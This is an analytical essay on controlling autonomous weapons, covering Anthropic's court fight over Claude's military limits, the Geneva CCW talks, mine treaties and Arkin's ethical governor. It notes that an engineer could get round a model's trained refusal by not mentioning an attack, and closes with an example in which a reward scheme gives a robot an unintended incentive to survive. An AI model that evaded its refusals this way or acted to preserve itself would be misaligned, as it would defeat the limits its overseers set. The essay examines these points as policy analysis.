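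Supervised weapons that protect a base from drones will often be exempt from the senior review already. The ordinary safety and legal reviews are much of what remains, and the memo speeds up both. Ten days may well be enough to review a gun that shoots at small drones, and slow approval can also get soldiers killed. But under the memo, refusing a weapon takes a reviewer more work than approving it, just as refusing a name took more work for the officers who used Lavender. Corn's safeguard can work only if somebody in the development process can say no without harming his own position.

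### Anthropic's two limits

Armed forces increasingly buy AI from commercial companies, which can attach conditions to a sale. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to do so.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The usage policy for the Department of Defense allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

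On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, including those with OpenAI and other suppliers. Such a clause permits a great deal for autonomous weapons, because the department's own directive allows weapons that attack without anyone's approval, and breaking a directive is not necessarily breaking the law. Even a supplier that got the department to promise compliance with Directive 3000.09 would not have secured a human in the loop, and the department could later waive the review or rewrite the directive.

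Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on technical grounds, telling the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military on operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

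At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, the dispute was more about who has the authority to rule out a weapon than about any planned weapon.

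Hegseth's worry was reasonable, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander with equipment from fifty suppliers, each setting its own conditions, could not be sure what would work in a crisis. But refusing to sell a product for one purpose is much weaker than a veto, because the army can buy from someone else. The people who built a model are also likely to know its failures best, and the directive's testing rules are meant to expose such failures.

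Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare was narrower than the public quarrel suggested. American forces began bombing Iran the day after the deadline, and Maven reportedly used Claude to rank targets for the strikes. Because people approved those targets, the limit apparently did not apply, no matter how quickly they gave approval. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

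### Two courts and two statutes

Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic went to court in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes that different courts review.

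On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had shown no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

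The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the department's decision, citing "an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the decision by two votes to one. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the statute in this case covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a technology works. That is broader than the definition in Lin's case, which was about hostile sabotage.

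Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

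Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and contract work, while Lin's order against the wider measures apparently stands. The judges ruled on how the government may treat a supplier, so the cases don't settle how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs.

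### What a supplier can see or stop

Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy limits the department only by contract, and that the company can't enforce it technically or directly see how the department uses Claude once the model is running on the department's systems. The version for national security work has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The department originally relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its deployed models, but backed away from this in court.

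Anthropic would therefore probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a news report or a customer's question. It could then sue or refuse to supply the next version, but only long after the attack.

Katsas was describing how a supplier can train a model before delivery to refuse certain requests. According to MeriTalk, the majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Such training builds a contract term into the model as a limit that works without anyone monitoring it.

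Training a model to refuse requests is badly suited to enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons. Suppose a radar-hunting missile sent its sensor readings to a language model to check whether they matched an air-defence radar. An analyst might send the same query, and the text would not show whether a person would check the answer or the missile would attack the radar. A model trained to refuse all such queries would be useless to the analyst, and an engineer could get round a narrower refusal by not mentioning an attack.

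A contractual limit has some value even if nobody can monitor compliance, because government lawyers would advise against a forbidden use and officers who saw one might report it. But the department has to be willing to sign the contract. Anthropic told the court that the government's response could cost the company hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, and other suppliers were free to take the work on the department's terms.

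A better contract might keep the supplier's limit but have someone else monitor compliance. The weapon or its control station could log whether a person had approved each attack, and an inspector with a security clearance could read the logs afterwards. The supplier would learn only whether the department had complied. This would also address the fear that a weapon might fail to engage, since nobody outside the chain of command could switch anything off during a battle.

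## Mines and the Geneva talks: limits on time, place and targets

The American rule that a weapon must finish its attacks within a set time and area resembles much older rules on mines. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, and by then the person who laid it may be far away or dead. He cannot approve the attack or call it off. States that wanted to restrain mines therefore limited how long a mine may stay dangerous, where armies may lay it and what they may use it against. Since 2024, diplomats in Geneva have been drafting similar limits for autonomous weapons.

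### Mines that must go dead

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 followed the Russo-Japanese War, in which loose sea mines had killed fishermen and merchant sailors. It requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo as soon as it has missed. The one-hour limit also restricts how far a live mine can drift, to less than four kilometres in a two-knot current.

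Navies have not reliably met the 1907 standard, which requires anchored mines to become harmless once they break loose. In 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, mines that had apparently broken loose in the Black Sea drifted into Turkish and Romanian waters, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

The wording is also outdated. It covers mines that explode on contact, but in the Second World War Germany laid magnetic mines, which explode when a ship passes nearby. Another article forbids mining an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, so a navy can avoid the ban by stating any other purpose.

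Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines that guns or aircraft scatter from a distance. Out of 10,000 such mines, no more than 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than 10 still work after 120 days. If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in only 1% of them. That is achievable if the two mechanisms fail independently, but a bad production batch could make both defective.

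Under the protocol, an army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must normally mark and fence the area and have soldiers watch it, unless the mines have a timer that destroys or disables them.

This is a firmer standard than the "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks in Directive 3000.09, because an inspector can test a batch of mines against it, though it is much harder to check on a battlefield. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol existed. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor in one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand that had failed to self-destruct. That number is compatible with a failure rate below 10 per cent, and many of the mines may have had flat batteries, but the people clearing them had to treat each one as live.

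A timer also does not limit whom a mine can kill while it is active, so a mine that meets the standard can still kill a child who steps on it on the second day.

### The December 2025 draft

Amended Protocol II belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group had to work by consensus, so any party could block an agreement. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft between sessions.

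GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, records only provisional agreement, with no part final until the whole text is agreed. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system in the usual way, as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by itself. A weapon still counts if a person has set its target parameters, or if an army can use it without killing anyone.

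The group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, objects to the word. People always do some of the identifying, such as when they decide which radar signals mark an enemy battery. He thinks a state could point to a small human contribution like this and claim that its weapon falls outside the definition.

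The draft's prohibitions mostly restate existing law, so an army that already obeys the law of war would have to change little to comply with them. The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for any other reason. It also prohibits aiming autonomous weapons at civilians, or using them when the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires.

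The practical restraints are measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. States should limit the types of targets a weapon can attack, how long and where it can operate, and how many engagements it can carry out by itself. They should keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. Users should be able to switch it off in good time, or it should destroy or disable itself, as the mines are supposed to.

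The effects of limits on time and area multiply. If farm vehicles that a weapon might mistake for tanks appear at a steady rate across the countryside, a weapon that searches an area ten kilometres by ten for two hours will encounter about 300 times as many of them as one that searches two kilometres by two for ten minutes. A modest cut in both limits is therefore likely to prevent more mistaken attacks than a large improvement in the software.

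A cap on engagements works differently, because it limits the damage once the software has gone wrong. A drone that can attack only once can carry out only one mistaken attack. But an army can launch fifty such drones against the same village, so the cap limits little unless a commander applies it to the whole operation. The draft suggests this by listing the number of engagements as part of the operation's scale.

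None of these limits includes a number. The mine protocol could set one because a mine does much the same thing wherever it lies, but a two-hour limit on an autonomous weapon may be cautious over open sea and reckless over a town. States may have good reasons to let commanders set the numbers, but commanders could then always set loose limits.

### What survived in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. It was actually early morning on 5 September, but the chair had stopped the official clock. He summarised the result at a preparatory meeting a week later, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is an automatic transcript and not an official record.

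By his account, the report characterises the weapons, sets out prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law, and includes a requirement for control and human judgement. It also contains measures to reduce risk and hold people responsible. It recommends that the parties endorse these elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design, development or ethical considerations. The text also lacks the June 2026 draft's wording on whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The chair says it instead requires that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening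 the text.

It also says the report now covers only international humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. The chair's summary uses a slightly different phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles wording the United States proposed during the session. Bangladesh and Panama wanted a broader reference so that human rights law would clearly apply too. Israel objected to broader wording because it might import obligations from other branches of law.

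Austria complained after the adoption that "important paragraphs" had been deleted and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The day before, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Austria had named one of these paragraphs and said that it covered manufacturing, among other things. That paragraph had probably replaced one in the December draft under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

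The chair said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and suggested that it could return in future negotiations. Brazil also regretted the loss. The removal matters because a rule on use applies only once a war has begun, when the weapon is already in the arsenal and the commander may have nothing else to send. A rule on manufacture would apply years earlier, when Corn wants most of the checking done.

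The limits on time, area and targets were still in the draft at the start of the final week. In its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch praised the restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. But the chair's suggested revisions left out the limit on the number of engagements. The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted report mentions whether it was.

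The Red Cross and Canada also disagreed about whether every limit had to apply. In the United Nations transcript of that debate, the Red Cross pointed out that the wording was already weak, because some measures required only that a user "can" impose a limit. It wanted every measure to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, so in its view a commander could presumably rely on a short time limit and leave the area wide.

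### Why the order of three words mattered

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgement", which might not require the control to be human.

Israel welcomed the change, arguing that the old wording suggested someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, a person can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan or the decision to switch it on. The United Kingdom supported the new word order because it sees human mechanisms as only one part of the control an armed force needs. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" linked to both nouns. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

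If humans need not exercise control at every point, a boundary that engineers coded into a missile can count as control. That seems reasonable, because a drone that turns back at a river is under better control than one whose supervisor is asleep. The danger is that a state could describe everything in the software as control and reduce human judgement to one decision at launch.

Singapore opposed a stricter version that would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation. In air defence, for example, they may have only seconds to intervene, even less time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had. But states could write an exception for defence against missiles without giving the same freedom to a weapon that spends two hours looking for tanks.

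The Red Cross took a position that both camps could partly accept. It said the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in each attack. So a user must be able to anticipate and limit those effects. The Red Cross therefore puts great weight on time, area and target type, which are nearly all a user can still control once nobody is monitoring the weapon.

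### Two drones and a jammed link

These restraints apply only to weapons that count as autonomous, and some drones used in the war in Ukraine are hard to classify. Both armies jam the radio links of small attack drones. Manufacturers have responded with software that, if the link fails, can steer the drone into a vehicle the operator has already marked on screen. Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so a person can keep control until impact.

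The chair's text excludes weapons that attack a target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. According to a United Nations transcript, he recorded a few hours before the adoption that the group understood this phrase to mean a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people specify only a category, and the machine decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

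Suppose a Ukrainian operator marks a Russian armoured vehicle on his screen when the drone is 500 metres away, and jamming then cuts the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone needs about 18 seconds to arrive. Nobody can stop it during that time, but the operator chose this particular vehicle, so on the chair's reading the attack is not autonomous. It resembles a pilot launching an AMRAAM at an aircraft he has picked. If the crew climbed out with their hands up in those 18 seconds, the drone would still hit the vehicle, as a shell already in flight would.

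Now suppose the operator sends a drone into the same valley with orders to attack any tank it finds. Because he has chosen only a category of target and the drone selects the individual tank, it counts as autonomous, and the restrictions on autonomous weapons would apply to it even if it uses the same airframe and camera.

Many attacks fall between these. An operator might see three tanks leave a village and send a drone after "those three". The drone selects which one to hit, but people have identified the formation, so the attack apparently stays outside the definition. If the tanks have driven into a wood by the time the drone arrives, it may find four tanks, one of them from another unit. The chair's explanation does not cover a drone that loses its target and picks up a similar one. It would make sense to treat the new target as the machine's choice, because no person selected it.

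In another United Nations transcript, Ireland raised a related worry that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Ireland supported Brazil's proposal to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. They have a good point, because an operator's choice is nearly as good after 18 seconds as when it was made, but after two hours the targeted column may have driven into a town.

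Several states and the Red Cross preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that this would require a person to determine each target in the group, so a commander could not describe a whole class of vehicles as a group. South Korea thought the change would make the wording redundant, and Spain insisted on the chair's word order. The chair kept his version and relied on his recorded explanation to rule out that broad reading. The explanation does this fairly well, but a later government may give a statement read aloud in a meeting less weight than the text.

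He also stressed that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of" rather than what its makers designed it to do. A drone with both a marking mode and a search mode can select its own targets, so it may count as autonomous even when its operator marks every vehicle. The exclusion for targets chosen by people suggests that it would not count in that case. The United States settled a similar problem in Directive 3000.09 by requiring senior review of a weapon built for both uses. A capability test is also hard to enforce from outside, because a software update can add a search mode without changing anything an inspector could see.

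### Weapons that target people

The December draft forbids attacks on civilians by autonomous weapons but lets armies use them against soldiers. In a working paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, including soldiers, and restricting all others to military objectives "by nature".

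A tank is a military objective by nature, wherever it is, but a school is one only by use, while soldiers occupy it. If a school is on an autonomous weapon's target list and the soldiers leave an hour after launch, the weapon will attack a civilian building. Restricting weapons to tanks, warships and similar objects greatly reduces this risk. It also makes the rule easier to code, because the machine has to recognise a shape or a signal rather than work out what people are doing inside a building.

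The ban on targeting people has a moral as well as a practical basis. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026), by which they meant machines selecting human beings as targets.

The word "directly" matters because an anti-tank drone also kills people. The Red Cross would allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside, but not to hunt the same crew once they had left it. The difference is that a crew under attack from a tank-hunting drone can save themselves by climbing out and walking away, which is no escape from a weapon that has a human body as its target profile. If a soldier throws down his rifle, the machine has to recognize this as surrender, which was the difficulty in Anitin's trench.

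States drew a similar line for mines. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines leaves anti-vehicle mines alone, although they kill people too.

A general might reply that infantry do much of the fighting, and that under the ban an army would have to keep using artillery against them, which may kill more bystanders than a careful machine would. Russia argues more broadly that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. Nobody has published evidence that a machine can spare the surrendering and the wounded as well as a soldier can, so for now the risk that it can't seems to favour the ban. Such evidence would weaken the practical case for the ban, and supporters would then have to rely on the moral case.

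The draft does not contain this ban, and neither does the adopted report, as far as the published accounts show. Human Rights Watch told the September session that the prohibitions should also cover weapons that target people, but said this could wait for later negotiations.

Under the Red Cross's proposal for the remaining weapons, an attack begins when somebody activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike within the set area and time will be lawful. Sari objects that the law requires an attacker to verify the particular object he will hit. An operator can establish in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that what the sensor detects an hour later will be a rocket launcher rather than, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

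Sari therefore thinks the machine has to do part of the verification. He describes two Israeli weapons that already do this. Harpy compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. SPICE-250, a guided bomb, learns before the strike what types of target look like, then compares them with its camera images. In both cases, people decide beforehand which kinds of object are lawful targets, and the weapon checks whether a particular object is one of them.

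He sees three ways to design a weapon to handle the remaining checks. It can hand the decision back to a person, which is slow and fails if the enemy jams the link. It can make the legal assessment itself, but current machines cannot judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. Or it can break off any attack that raises a question it cannot handle. The last option is the easiest to build, but the weapon would have to abandon many lawful attacks, including any that might damage a civilian's house.

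Sari is right that no one can verify an object before the machine has found it, but the Red Cross's strict limits can partly make up for this. If a commander sends a radar-hunting missile over open sea for ten minutes, almost anything that matches its target library will be an enemy ship, so his judgement before launch is nearly as good as a separate judgement about the target. That is not true over a busy coast, where the safest design would be a missile that breaks off its attack. The two proposals could be combined, with the commander setting tight limits and the machine abandoning its attack if it meets something he did not foresee when setting them.

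### No mention of danger to the operator

The risks mentioned in the December draft are harm to civilians and unintended engagements. The draft doesn't mention danger to the person using the weapon, nor does the chair's summary of the adopted report or Human Rights Watch's account.

The law of war has never made the right to attack depend on being in danger. Limits on time, place and target also work when the attacker is in no danger. A timer, for example, can restrain a mine even though a mine feels no fear. Of all the restraints that states have placed on weapons, these limits are probably the easiest to transfer to a machine, because they never relied on the character or fears of the person using the weapon.

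Even so, the draft has no rule demanding more care when only equipment is at risk. By Schulzke's reasoning, there is no excuse for an autonomous weapon to fire on an uncertain target when no troops are nearby. The draft could have prohibited this, but it instead calls for human judgement that suits the context. An army could use that wording to argue that danger to its own troops justifies less human involvement, as Singapore came close to doing for air defence.

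In September, Turkey came closest to mentioning danger, but it was danger to the machine. Turkey stated its understanding that one paragraph does not prevent a weapon from performing autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation", within limits that a person has authorised. The statement doesn't distinguish between a drone that harmlessly swerves to avoid a missile and one that fires on the missile's crew.

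### Who wants a treaty

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty by the end of the September session. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its parties and four more than the coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted in August. Austria urged the parties to negotiate from the adopted text and said that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

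Russia told the same preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and opposed moving the subject elsewhere. China welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

Turkey joined the consensus on conditions that would leave the text with very little force. It declared that the elements created no new legal obligations, and that "must" referred only to duties a state already had. Turkey has not joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so some of those duties may be narrower for it than for most of Europe. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. The fact that both Austria and Turkey can support the report is stronger evidence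 of agreement on its wording than on what states have to do.

The CCW parties took up the report at a five-day review conference in November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

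The expert group now has two years to do this. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

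The decision goes further than the earlier mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but any one party can still block a binding text in 2028 because adoption requires consensus. Supporters could then turn to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees that called for the negotiation of an instrument. States unhappy with Amended Protocol II took a similar route when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. The ban led most countries to give up those mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

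## Arkin's ethical governor: restraint and guilt in software

The limits diplomats discussed in Geneva mostly bind the person who switches on a weapon. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build such limits into the weapon itself. In the late 2000s his laboratory wrote two programs for an armed robot. The "ethical governor" checks each attack against the law of war just before the robot fires. The "ethical adaptor" takes weapons away from a robot that has done more harm than it predicted. The U.S. Army Research Office supported the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

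### How the governor decides

Arkin borrowed the name "governor" from the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as dropping a bomb, and the governor sits between that software and the weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the conditions that a proposed attack has to meet.

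1. A person has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it can try to get a better look.
3. The attack violates no prohibition. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement.
4. At least one obligation requires the attack. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, and one in the prototype was to attack enemy convoys.
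5. The expected civilian harm is acceptable given the target's military value.

In logical notation, the robot may fire only if

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

D means a person has authorised force and the robot has identified the target. Each F is a violated prohibition, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means the harm is proportionate. One violated prohibition blocks the attack, however many obligations apply. If no obligation applies, the robot holds fire even against a lawful target. By contrast, Patriot's automatic mode fired unless somebody stopped it.

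When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor sends friendly troops a request to take him prisoner.

Engineers store each rule as a short record with its legal source, a plain description, an on-off switch and a logical test. The test for cultural property is whether the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Commanders can change the rules of engagement for each mission. Engineers store the law of war separately, and changing it requires two-key permission.

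### A funeral and a taxi

In one simulation, loosely based on a real event, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The soldiers are inside the zone where the aircraft may attack, and its control software proposes an attack. The governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

This rule is cruder than the law, which protects cultural property but not every soldier near it. The engineers replaced a legal judgement with a distance on a map. The result was humane, but only because somebody had marked the cemetery. A governor relying on the outdated American target records for Minab would have had no prohibition to enforce.

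In another simulation, the aircraft finds a convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The rules oblige it to attack, so the program looks for a point at which to release a 500-pound bomb. It rejects points that would damage the hospital or the flats and chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi.

The program accepted this because of a table that sets the permitted civilian harm for each of five levels of military value. At the lowest level, the robot may attack only if it predicts no civilian harm. The convoy was at the second level, which permits a little harm, and the highest level permits even heavy harm. Arkin's team made up the values for the demonstration, but any real version would need a similar table. The table works much like the fixed allowance that Israeli officers described for strikes on junior militants. Whoever fills it in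 makes the proportionality judgement that the software later looks up.

The search for a weapon also does less than it could to spare civilians, because it starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the first would cause unacceptable harm. In the prototype, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet. A Hellfire might have spared the taxi, but the program never evaluated it because the bomb had already passed. Arkin's team based this part of the design on Walzer's principle that a soldier must try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely tolerate them. By that standard the aircraft should have tried its missiles first, even at a greater risk that the convoy would get away.

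### A number called guilt

The adaptor, which Arkin designed with Patrick Ulam, compares the predicted harm with the harm the robot caused after it has fired. If the difference exceeds a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt. They stress that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" refers only to a variable that changes its behaviour.

They adapted the formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

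Guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the weighted sum of the different kinds of harm. The threshold θ is set for each robot before the mission. The factor a reduces guilt on important missions. It is 1 when military necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high. In the demonstration, the weights are 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for civilian casualties beyond the permitted level, and 25 for excessive damage to buildings. A friendly casualty has infinite weight, so a single one disarms the robot.

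The test involved a simulated robot helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. Troops nearby then find two civilians dead, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. Arkin's team calculates the guilt, with no deduction for θ, as

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, and the most destructive class has the lowest. The robot's new guilt total exceeds the limit for bombs, so it can no longer use them and attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles. It again kills more civilians than it predicted, which raises the total to the maximum of 100. All its weapons then shut down, though it can still scout. Guilt never falls during a mission, and only an operator's override or a review afterwards can restore the weapons.

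Disarming a robot after such mistakes is sensible, because unexpected deaths are evidence that its estimates are wrong. A commander might well pull out a human crew for the same reason.

But the adaptor responds more to unexpected harm than to the deaths themselves. If a robot correctly predicts that an attack will kill ten civilians, and the attack is important enough to permit those deaths, the robot's own assessment adds no guilt. The formula also counts military importance twice, once in setting how much harm is excessive and again in the factor a. The same two deaths and damaged building would score 77 on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity.

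The total also depends on someone finding the bodies. If no troops had been nearby, the robot would have counted only the building and scored 18.75. An army that bombs places it cannot visit would often have no body count to enter. If an army recorded every dead person as a terrorist, as Israel reportedly did with those Lavender had marked, the civilian part of the score would stay at zero.

In the demonstration, the guilt total covers one aircraft on one mission. Fifty aircraft with the same error could each kill two civilians, a hundred in all, before any of them lost the use of weapons other than its bombs. An army could fix this by sharing the total across the fleet, so that an error by one aircraft would restrict all of them.

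### What the simulations left out

Arkin's team tested both programs in MissionLab, its own robot simulator. The tests show that the software can apply its rules once it has the facts, but not that a robot can establish those facts. The design assumes accurate identification of targets, which Arkin and colleagues admit was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected better sensors and faster processing to eventually make machines better than people at identifying targets.

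The team also describes the guilt weights as arbitrary placeholders. It planned, but had not built, a review after each mission that could turn mistakes into new prohibitions. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether or when the Department of Defense would use Arkin's system.

Later projects applied the same idea to easier problems. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2017), Arkin describes underwater vehicles from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School that check their plans against constraints and stay out of forbidden areas. A vehicle can do this with a map and a good estimate of its position, without having to tell a soldier from a farmer. Arkin thought in 2017 that ethical software for the battlefield was probably "a decade or two away".

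### Holding fire when there is nothing to lose

Arkin has argued since at least 2009 that robots could behave better than soldiers. The first reason he lists is that they can act conservatively. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of its target, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary (Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*).

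CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the U.S. military, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, and a longer look might have saved the girls.

Arkin also cites a 2006 Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. This is decent evidence that emotion makes soldiers behave worse, but weaker evidence about when they shoot, because "mistreating" included kicking people and damaging property.

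Lewis's figures for drone strikes in Afghanistan suggest that we shouldn't expect too much restraint just because the operator is safe. Even if a machine can safely wait before firing, its designers still have to program it to do so.

Suppose a robot's software puts the probability that a target is hostile at 0.9. Wrongly killing a civilian has a cost of 100. Waiting would settle the target's identity, but carries a 0.2 chance of losing the robot, which has a value of L. Then

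Expected cost of firing now = (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10

Expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × L

If L is 5, the expected loss from waiting is 1 and the robot waits. If L is 60, the expected loss is 12 and it fires. The two options are equal when L is 50. The target and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the robot fires in the second only because its designers gave it a higher value.

The example supports Arkin as long as designers keep L low. If the shooter were a soldier whose life counted as much as the civilian's, the loss from waiting would be 20 and he would fire. He would wait only if he valued the civilian's life at more than twice his own. Few armies would ask a soldier to value his own life that low, though they can assign a robot that low a value.

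But a robot can have a high L without a self-preservation rule. Suppose engineers reward the control software with 5 points for each target destroyed, and the robot can expect to destroy twelve more if it survives. Losing the robot then means losing 60 points, so it fires. The reward has given the robot an incentive to survive, though its designers may believe it has none.

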